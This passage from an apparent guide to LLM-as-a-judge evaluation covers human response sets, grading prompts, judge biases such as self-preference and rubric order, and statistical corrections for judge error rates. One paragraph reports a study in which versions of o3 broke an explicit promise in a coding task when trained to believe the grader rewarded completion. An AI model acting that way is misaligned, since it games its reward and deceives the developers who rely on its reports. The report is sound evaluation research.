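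They had no response sets from people, so they modelled the sets with a number, β. For toxicity, β is the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted a toxic grade as reasonable. Take a comment that 30 of 100 raters call toxic. If β is 0, only those 30 consider a toxic grade reasonable. If β is 0.3, another 21 of the remaining 70 do too, for a total of 51. A site that removes comments when at least half of raters would accept a toxic grade would keep this comment if β is 0 and remove it if β is 0.3, even though the raters' forced choices are identical.

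The researchers tested judges on two jobs. In content filtering, a judge does well if its decisions to keep or remove comments match those based on the human response sets. In prevalence estimation, it does well if its estimate of the share of toxic comments matches the one based on those sets. They then checked whether the judge with the best agreement score was also the best at each job.

The final version of the study covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, which also include the relevance and factual consistency of texts. Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The 31% is the maximum across all the experiments, so it shouldn't be read as the typical loss or as the result for toxicity. In one example on the software page, the usual method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's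 o3-mini, fourth.

The loss can be large even when people's forced choices capture every grade they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues assumed this was true of human raters grading the fluency of summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a measure that compared the full spread of human and model grades, even though its estimate was 28 percentage points further off. The models had resolved doubtful cases very differently, with estimates of β for this task ranging from 0.10 to 0.53.

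The usual method sometimes works. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest kappa was also the best at estimating prevalence. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until β for the human raters reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

That makes the human β the most important unknown in the study. The researchers varied it over the range they measured in the models, but nobody has shown that people fall in the same range. They also modeled doubt in only one direction, so a rater who chose "toxic" never counts as having considered "not toxic" reasonable. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead a team to choose a much worse judge, but not how often this happens with real graders. Its models are also old, so its rankings of particular judges are of little use today.

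### Collecting response sets

The simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues suggest is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option and tell graders to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For tone, the shop could offer "pass", "fail" and "either is reasonable". "Either is reasonable" differs from "cannot assess", which is for replies where a document is missing.

One objection to allowing "either" is that graders will choose it to avoid hard decisions. According to the software page, a forced choice only hides the uncertainty. That is a good reason to allow "either" for tone, where customers do react differently, but an "either" on refund facts should prompt someone to fix the definition.

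Response sets are harder to use on longer scales. Five grades allow 31 sets, too many to estimate from a few graders per item, so Guerdan and colleagues reduced their 1-to-5 scales to two grades. On a pass/fail question, marking both grades may take less effort than choosing between them, although the researchers haven't measured this.

To compare judges, the shop would ask each judge several times to list all the reasonable grades for each reply, then calculate the share of its answers that include "fail". It would subtract the share of graders who would accept "fail" for that reply, square the difference, and average the squares over all replies. If 51% of graders would accept "fail" for a reply, a judge that includes it 55% of the time has a squared error of 0.0016, and one that includes it 20% of the time has a squared error of 0.0961.

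A team that already has forced-choice labels doesn't have to relabel everything. It can collect both forced-choice answers and response sets on about 100 items, estimate how graders choose when they are unsure, and adjust the remaining labels accordingly. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having complete response sets. The method assumes that graders choose in much the same way on every item when they are unsure.

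When even that is impossible, the study gives inconsistent advice on which agreement measure to use. The main text recommends one form of KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and advises against the reverse form. A caption in the appendix reverses this advice, and the software page recommends a third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three use the full distribution of grades, which keeps more information than a majority vote.

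### What a single final label hides

Teams usually combine several grades into one label, and the result can depend on the rule they choose. If the shop counts a safety reply as a failure when either electrician fails it, the failure rate is 15%. If both have to fail it, the rate is 5%. If a third electrician decides the ten disputed replies, the rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. When a report gives only the final rate, readers can't see that the first two electricians disagreed on two-thirds of the replies that either of them failed.

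Majority voting corrects most careless mistakes. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help when graders share a misunderstanding, and it can overrule the one person who noticed a problem. If two annotators pass a reply that advises plugging a hot kettle into an extension lead and an electrician fails it, the majority label is "pass". A 3–2 split also gets the same label as a 5–0 result, so a judge scored against these labels loses as much credit for failing a disputed reply as for failing one that everyone passed.

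In adjudication, the graders discuss a disputed reply until they agree, or a senior colleague decides. Discussion can catch mistakes that a vote would miss, because one grader may point out a line the others overlooked. But a junior grader may defer to a senior one, and the final labels contain no disagreement, however much the graders disagreed at first. A team therefore shouldn't report agreement after discussion as a measure of reliability.

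Adjudication can also remove the cases a team most needs to see. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how researchers who sort interview material into themes sometimes keep awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" group, because they can show that the themes need to change. The shop can likewise keep its disputed cases by storing every grader's original grade, the final label and the reason for any change. If several disputed replies involve warm plugs, for example, the safety definition probably needs a clause about them.

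*AI Evals* recommends a single decision-maker, which leaves no disagreement to record. Having that person regrade old replies will reveal their slips, but not the cases where a second expert would reasonably have chosen another grade. The shop can at least ask its refunds manager to mark the replies that could reasonably have received a different grade, and then have someone else grade those first.

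## Prompting a language model to grade, and the errors it makes

The shop wants an LLM judge to check refund facts. Most of the definition it wrote for human graders can go straight into the prompt. The judge also needs the documents to check against, and the shop's software needs a verdict it can read. A complete prompt could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | "Grade one reply from a shop's support assistant. Check only whether it gives correct refund information. Ignore tone and style. If the assistant hands the customer to a colleague, answer 'handed over'." |
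| Context | The customer's message, the order record, the refund policy in force that day, and the reply |
| Definition | The "pass" and "fail" definitions from the shop's rubric for refund information, word for word |
| Borderline examples | The reply with the free return label, marked "pass", and the one with "We usually cover return costs", marked "fail" |
| Reference answer | "One fully correct reply would be: 'You'll get your full $64 back within five days of the kettle reaching our warehouse. Please send it with the prepaid label we've emailed you.'" |
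| Reasons | "For each fact, quote the words in the reply and the line of the policy or order record that you checked them against." |
| Missing information | "If a document is missing and the rest doesn't already show a mistake, answer 'cannot assess' and name the document." |
| Output | "Return a JSON object with the field 'reasons' followed by the field 'verdict'." (JSON is a standard text format for data.) |

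### Which parts have evidence behind them

The reference answer has the best experimental support. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score responses from 1 to 5, with a reference answer and its grade included in the prompt. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small 24B, and the 32B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Their scores matched human scores best when the reference had a grade of 5. A reference with a lower grade pulled the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models towards that grade. The shop should therefore show the judge a reply that fully deserves a pass. Someone has to write one for every order, which is feasible for a fixed test set of 200 messages but not for live conversations.

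Graded examples bring smaller gains. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark university chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria. Five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. They corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. A much older and smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%. Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's software, balances passes and failures among the examples to avoid biasing the judge toward passing answers. The chemistry examples weren't chosen for being borderline, so the test doesn't show whether borderline ones work better. The argument for using them is still that they show where the line between a pass and a failure is.

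The evidence on asking a judge for reasons before its grade is contradictory. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that asking for reasons first was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar, a test with answer pairs designed to mislead a judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had judges rate answers from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, GPT-4o graded the better answer higher 85.1% of the time with an explanation and 84.0% without. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 69.6% with an explanation and 72.2% without. These are 2024 models, and many current ones reason before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so the shop should try both versions on its own labelled replies.

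A judge's reasons are useful because an engineer can check the lines they quote. But a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the judge reached its verdict that way.

The reasons for the other parts are mostly practical. The judge needs a "cannot assess" option for the same reason human graders do. A fixed format lets software find the verdict, although some models can't keep to one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for grading, failed when the prompt asked for only a number or a "yes" or "no". The shop should count and report unreadable verdicts, because dropping them could change the failure rate.

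*AI Evals* suggests testing the context in a grading prompt by removing one piece at a time and comparing the verdicts with human labels. If agreement doesn't fall, the piece can stay out. *AI Evals* also advises reading some disagreements before letting software search for a better prompt, since rewording can't fix a wrong label or supply a missing document. RAND included one such search in its comparison and favoured a simple rubric.

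### Reading a score from the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before it writes each one, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When the next token is a grade, most software keeps only the grade the model writes, which is usually the likeliest. The alternative is to average all the grades, weighted by their probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

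G-Eval introduced this method to LLM grading in 2023, after finding that stated grades often tied. Suppose a judge grades the clarity of two replies:

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest grade | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 3 | 3.85 |
| Reply B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 2.85 |

Both replies get a 3 if the shop records only the most likely grade, but their mean grades differ by a full point. The judge's remaining probability is all on higher grades for reply A and mostly on a lower grade for reply B.

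Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and three small open models, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded one answer at a time without explaining itself, the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Ties account for nearly all of this. GPT-4o's likeliest grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. A tie counted as half right, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, so we would expect a gain of

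0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points. A finer scale didn't have the same effect. With grades from 1 to 99, the likeliest grades tied in 20% of pairs.

Asking for reasons first makes the mean less useful, because the model's probability is usually concentrated on one grade once it has written an explanation. On RewardBench, asking for reasons first reduced the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length, and the gain from using the mean fell from 4.0 points to 2.3.

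The mean is better for ranking outputs than for deciding whether one is good enough. Girrbach and colleagues found that it improved judges' average accuracy at picking the better response by up to five points. But when they compared scores with human or GPT-4 ratings of single responses, ordinary grades from 1 to 10 did about as well. They also tried using the probability of "yes" as a score, but it was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so for the refund check the shop can just record the verdict. It might use the mean to rank replies by clarity, if the provider discloses the probabilities. If the provider doesn't, the shop can approximate the mean by averaging the grades from ten runs, at ten times the cost.

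### Verdicts that change, and grades that are too high

Girrbach and colleagues also had each of 12 open judges grade the same responses ten times. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, to 0.7. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent grade for a response 70% to 80% of the time. Llama 3 8B and Prometheus 2 7B did so 40% to 50% of the time.

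Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. Norman and colleagues cite tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1. But a judge that would split 60–40 between pass and fail now passes the reply every time, so the shop can't tell that the verdict was close. A consistent judge can also be badly biased. In Norman and colleagues' own pairwise comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, yet Gemini chose the answer in one of the two positions 62.5% of the time, and Qwen did so 69.2% of the time.

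The 12 judges were also generous. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave an average of between 7 and 8 even to responses that had lost a comparison with a better one. With most grades near the top, many pairs tied:

| Judge and scale | Better response scored higher | Higher or tied | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% |
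| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% |

"Better" here means preferred by GPT-4. The longer scale broke many ties, but it also made InternLM2.5 score the worse response higher more often (31.9% of pairs, up from 14.1%).

These judges had no reference answer, and most responses look good when a judge sees nothing better. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses until the prompt included a reference answer that deserved a 5. Specific criteria can instead make judges too strict. With the Japanese medical rubrics, all nine judges were stricter than the physicians. The shop therefore can't just subtract a point from every score on the assumption that its judge is lenient.

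### The order and names of the grades

Judges that compare two answers often favour the answer in one position. A judge that grades a single reply can similarly favour a grade because of its place in the list of options.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether a grade's position in a five-grade rubric affects how often six open models choose it. They listed the grades in ten different orders, so that each grade appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time. When there were several responses to choose between, reordering the rubric changed the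 winner on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Pass/fail grading doesn't avoid the problem, because for five of the six judges the preference was strongest with two or nine grades and weakest with three or five.

Averaging grades over several random orders reduces the effect. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Agreement with human ratings rose mainly for judges with a strong preference, so it makes sense to measure the preference before making three times as many calls. Autorubric uses fewer calls by shuffling the options only once for each item. This stops the preference from pushing every grade the same way, but a reply may still get the wrong grade because of the order in which its options appeared.

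The order and names of the grades also affect how closely a model's scores match human ones. Li and colleagues changed the order of the rubric and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. On one dataset, running the rubric from 5 down to 1 raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.553 to 0.575 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 0.504 to 0.489. Roman numerals left GPT-4o's correlation almost unchanged but lowered Qwen3 8B's to 0.461. Because the same change helped one judge and hurt another, the results hardly support a general rule, though Li and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts such as descending order or letter grades. The shop would do better to pick one layout and keep it, so that its monthly figures stay comparable.

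### Length

Early LLM judges had a reputation for preferring long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in 21 judges, including models from early 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But they used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation can't show how a judge responds when only the length changes.

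*Judging the Judges* tested this more directly by lengthening answers with filler. Three judges, including Llama, preferred the longer versions. Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All the judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one with at least 88% accuracy.

Both studies used comparisons, and irrelevant features tend to affect direct grades less. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) looked at direct scores from one LLM-based system that marks test responses. Meaningless padding made little difference, and repeated text generally lowered the score. Other judges may behave differently. Autorubric has no specific remedy for length. The shop can test its own judge by adding three empty sentences to 20 failing replies and counting how many now pass.

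### Judges that favour their own model

Suppose the shop's current assistant runs on one company's model, the candidate runs on another's, and the judge is the same model as the candidate. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this situation with 12 models that each wrote answers and graded everyone's. On two of their benchmarks, code could check every criterion, so they knew exactly when a judge was wrong. They calculated

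self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. Part of GPT-5's figure reflects the difficulty of the problems, because a strong model fails mainly on hard ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. When the problems were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest group. On simple formatting instructions, most models' ratios were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

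Even a modest ratio can mislead the shop. Suppose both assistants get 20 of 200 replies wrong. If the judge misses 20% of the current assistant's failures, it reports 16 failures, or 8% of replies. With a ratio of 1.5, it misses 30% of the candidate's failures and reports 14, or 7%. The candidate looks slightly better, although both fail equally often.

On HealthBench, where many criteria require judgement, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected from its general severity, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. The two Llama 4 judges showed no such preference. Because the benchmark has no correct verdicts for these answers, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the standard.

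Hiding the model's name does little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, showing judges who had written each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, although we would expect an increase. Judges favoured other models from their own family about as much as themselves, so using a sibling model as the judge doesn't help either. Self-preference also persisted in seven of eight judges when the prompt had no rubric. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that rubric design is not an effective remedy, because removing a rubric doesn't test whether a better one would help. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference on criteria about following instructions than on those about communication or emergency referrals.

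*AI Evals* says it is usually fine to use the same model to generate and grade outputs, provided its grades agree with human labels. This is reasonable when the shop tracks one assistant over time, since the judge's bias will probably be similar each month. To compare assistants built on different models, the shop should use a judge from neither family, or check the judge against human labels for each assistant separately. A panel of judges from several families also reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, and five judges need five times as many calls as one.

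### Fixed checklists and checked quotations

Another approach leaves the judge less to interpret. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, introduced a method called RULERS, which has three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software then uses this exact version for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that the software can check against the text.
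3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic-weighted kappa. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the results were:

| Task | One direct score | Direct score, converted to the human scale | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
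| Essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The conversion alone accounts for about a third of the gain on school essays, and more than half on summaries and on text written from data. The gain also depends on having enough human scores. With only 100, RULERS did worse on summaries (0.339) than a converted direct score (0.374).

Agreement fell on every task when Hong and colleagues removed any one stage, but many of the drops were small compared with their margins of error. The judges were also old models, and the method needs new human scores for each new task.

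For a pass/fail check, the shop can use a few lines of code to confirm that every sentence the judge quotes appears in the reply or the policy. If a quotation is in neither, the shop can send the reply to a person. The code can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the verdict.

### What the remedies achieve

Besides shuffling the options, Autorubric can combine several judges, grade each criterion in a separate call, let judges answer "cannot assess", and require a written reason for each verdict. Shuffling adds almost no cost. Each extra judge adds a full set of calls, written reasons add text to pay for, and a person may have to grade any reply that a judge marks "cannot assess".

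Rao and Callison-Burch tested some of these settings on 80 of their synthetic chatbot conversations, with six criteria each. The first row shows how often each judge gave exactly the right grade with the default settings, and the others show the change in percentage points:

| Setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
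| Without graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Same judge, three or five votes | At most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Several remedies removed together | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

No remedy helped all three judges. Each setting ran only once, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. The choice of model made a far larger difference. A panel of all three judges was right 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it.

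The shop should therefore start with the strongest judge it can afford and add a remedy only for an error it has measured. Using three judges with three rubric orders each would raise the earlier estimate for a month's 40,000 judgements from $34–$234 to roughly $300–$2,100.

### When the grade becomes a training target

A judge's errors become more serious when developers use its grades as rewards in training, because training strengthens whatever earns a high grade. A flaw that affects one reply in a hundred can then become common, so the judge's accuracy on older replies is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on new ones. The model may also learn to do what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They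 trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the second these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version. High grades alone therefore can't show whether a model is doing what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. A second judge that played no part in the training provides a partial check. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model on Gemini 3 Flash's grades, its score on a 0-to-1 scale rose by 0.039 according to Gemini, but by only 0.023 according to GPT-5.4-mini, which could be chance.

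## Testing an LLM judge and correcting the rate it reports

The shop has written a prompt for its refund judge, but it doesn't yet know how often the judge misses a real failure or fails a good reply. Both errors distort the failure rate the judge reports. If the shop measures these errors by comparing the judge's grades with expert labels, it can decide whether to use the judge and can correct the rate.

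### Collecting and splitting the labels

The refunds manager labels replies as pass or fail without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the shop divides the labeled replies into three sets. *AI Evals* recommends using 10% to 20% as examples in the judge's prompt, 40% to 45% as a development set for comparing versions of the judge, and 40% to 45% as a test set for one final measurement. The development and test sets should each have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible.

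The usual range is 100 to 200 labels per failure type, but 100 is too few for this because it leaves at most 45 replies for the test set. The shop therefore collects 240 labeled replies, half of them failures, and uses 40 as prompt examples, 100 for development and 100 for the test.

If one reply in ten fails, the manager would have to read about 1,200 random replies to find 120 failures. The shop can look through complaints and repeat messages instead, but it shouldn't use the judge to search, because a set of failures the judge has flagged contains none of the ones it misses. Tested on that set, the judge would seem to catch nearly everything.

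skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026), a short checklist, recommends revising the judge until it catches more than 90% of failures and passes more than 90% of good outputs in the development set. A team can reach that target partly by luck. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts that would each catch 80% of failures in the long run. With only 50 failures in the development set, each result has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the results were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to catch about 90%. Real prompts tend to miss the same replies, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's score will usually still be too high.

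The test set gives a fair figure because the shop didn't use it to choose the prompt. If the shop revises the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs new test labels for another fair figure.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

The shop needs two numbers from the test set. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags. Overall accuracy mixes the two, and when failures are rare it mostly reflects how the judge treats good replies. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies fail:

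| | Refund judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged, out of 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Good replies flagged, out of 960 | 48 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.4% | 96.0% |

The judge that passes everything is useless, but it has higher accuracy than the refund judge. The refund judge flags 80 replies, of which only 32 are bad, and it reports a failure rate of 8% when the true rate is 4%.

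Researchers often publish only a judge's overall agreement with human labels. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to decide which of an AI agent's written instructions came into play during a task. They followed good practice by checking that two people could apply the rubric consistently, comparing the judge with the human labels, and then freezing its prompt before using it at scale. The judge agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time on whether an instruction had come into play, and it reported that 39% to 46% of instructions had. Readers can't tell from the agreement figure whether the judge's errors on the other 11.4% of labels cancel out or all run in one direction, which would shift the reported rate by about 11 points.

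### The alternative annotator test

The two error rates don't determine how good a judge has to be. One standard could be that it does as well as another annotator the shop could hire. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, but no answer key.

Suppose annotators A, B and C grade 100 replies. For each reply, the shop checks whether A or the judge agrees more with B and C. The judge agrees more on 6 replies, A agrees more on 10, and they tie on 84. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 90% of replies (ρ_judge = 0.90), and A does at least as well as the judge on 94% (ρ_A = 0.94).

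The null hypothesis is that the judge falls short of A by a margin ε or more:

H₀: ρ_judge ≤ ρ_A − ε

The margin is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon, Reichart and Dror set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test statistic is

t = (ρ_A − ρ_judge − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of replies and s, here 0.40, is the standard deviation of the reply-by-reply differences. With ε = 0.2, t is −4.0, and the judge wins against A even though A agreed with the others more often. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.5, which isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis. The shop repeats the comparison for B and C and adjusts for having run three tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

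Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. These models are old, but the results show how strongly a pass depends on the annotators. In one dataset, crowd workers named the relationship between two words. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items and still passed, probably because the workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On comparisons of chatbot answers, it matched the experts' majority on 68% of items and beat none of the three experts, although the small number of items also made them harder to beat.

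Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of one more annotator of the same kind, on similar items. It doesn't show that the annotators are right, and it can't resolve replies that have more than one reasonable grade. A useless judge can also pass the basic test when few replies fail. If 4 of 100 replies fail and all three annotators catch them, a judge that marks every reply as a pass ties with each annotator on the other 96. It trails each by only 0.04, well within the margin of 0.2, so it counts as beating all three. The shop would need to use the modified version of the test here, which Calderon and colleagues provide for lopsided labels.

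### Correcting the flagged share

A judge that passes this test can still report the wrong failure rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, T the true positive rate and F the false alarm rate. The judge flags a share T of the failures and a share F of the good replies, so

flagged share = θT + (1 − θ)F = F + θ(T − F)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged share − F) / (T − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose the refund judge flags 12% of 1,000 new replies. With T = 0.80 and F = 0.05, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%.

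With these error rates, the judge's figure is too high when the true failure rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. The figure also understates progress. If the true rate fell from 30% to 10%, the flagged share would fall from 27.5% to 12.5%, a drop of 15 points instead of 20.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop estimated T and F from the 50 failures and 50 passes in its test set, and it has to include their uncertainty. If n is the number of new replies and p is the flagged share, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance, here rewritten for failures, as

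[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² F(1 − F)/passes + θ² T(1 − T)/failures ] / (T − F)²

The three terms in the square brackets come to 0.000106, 0.000781 and 0.000028. Dividing their sum by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.0 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 17.2%, which is too wide to distinguish a very good assistant from a poor one.

Estimating the false alarm rate accounts for 85% of the variance. A rate of about 5% among 50 passes means that the judge wrongly flagged two or three replies. With two, the corrected failure rate is 10.5%, and with three it is 8.1%. Two false alarms in 50 are compatible with a long-run false alarm rate from about 1% to 13%. If that rate were 12%, false alarms alone could account for every flag the judge raised.

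More labelled passes are therefore the best remedy:

| Labels and replies | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 failures, 50 passes, 1,000 new replies | 1.4% to 17.2% |
| The same labels, but 10,000 new replies | 1.9% to 16.8% |
| 200 failures, 50 passes | 1.5% to 17.1% |
| 20 failures, 80 passes | 2.6% to 16.1% |
| 50 failures, 200 passes | 4.6% to 14.1% |
| 50 failures, 500 passes | 5.5% to 13.1% |

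Labelling 150 more passes shrinks the interval by 40%, while labelling 150 more failures or grading ten times as many replies with the judge hardly helps. Passes are also much easier to find. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the early error rates to decide how to divide the rest. Under their rule, the shop would label about four passes for every failure. A balanced set is still useful for developing the judge, because the shop needs enough failures to see which ones the judge misses.

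For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts before computing the interval. With 50 labels of each kind, the adjusted interval runs from 0% to 16%.

The shop could also estimate the failure rate without the judge. If the refunds manager graded 100 random replies and about 9% failed, the interval would be roughly 4% to 15%, narrower than the corrected judge gives with 100 balanced labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of expert grades, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs and that the labels come from a large random sample. A judge that is right about 90% of failures and 90% of passes does so only if the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy on both, the range is 6% to 94%. So a judge that only just meets the checklist's target is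 a poor choice for measuring a 9% failure rate. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

The judge also points to particular replies that may need fixing, and the shop can reuse its labels next month as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed.

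### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction skips the two error rates and measures how far the judge's average is from the expert's. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this as an alternative to building better judges: a team accepts that its judge is biased and uses a small set of human labels to remove the bias. The estimate is

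judge's rate on the new replies − (judge's rate on the labelled replies − expert's rate on the labelled replies)

Suppose the refunds manager grades another 200 replies, chosen at random, and fails 20. The judge flags 25 of the 200, 16 that the manager failed and 9 that the manager passed. The judge's rate is 12.5% and the manager's is 10%, so the judge's rate is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting this from the 12% the judge reported on the 1,000 new replies gives an estimated failure rate of 9.5%.

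This works only if the labelled replies are a random sample of the kind of replies the shop is measuring. In the balanced test set, half the replies fail and the judge flags about 42.5%, so the judge's rate seems to be 7.5 points too low. Adding 7.5 points to 12% would give 19.5%, which is badly wrong. The error-rate formula can use a balanced set because it measures the judge's errors on failures and passes separately.

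Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two corrections and also cover a tuned version of prediction-powered inference:

expert's rate on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's rate on the new replies − judge's rate on the labelled replies)

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary version, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ for pass/fail grades depends on how closely the judge tracks the expert and how many replies each has graded. For the shop it is 0.51. The same 200 labels then give:

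| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 12.0% | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| Expert's grades alone | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Error-rate correction | 9.3% | 4.2% to 14.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | 5.4% to 13.6% |
| Tuned version | 9.7% | 6.5% to 13.0% |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval only because it ignores the judge's errors. Chen and colleagues proved that, for large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate formula, and its tuned version is as precise as any method can be with pass/fail grades. The corrected intervals here follow the same order. The tuned version is as precise here as about 325 expert grades, so using the judge has saved the manager about 125 expert grades.

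### When the corrections break

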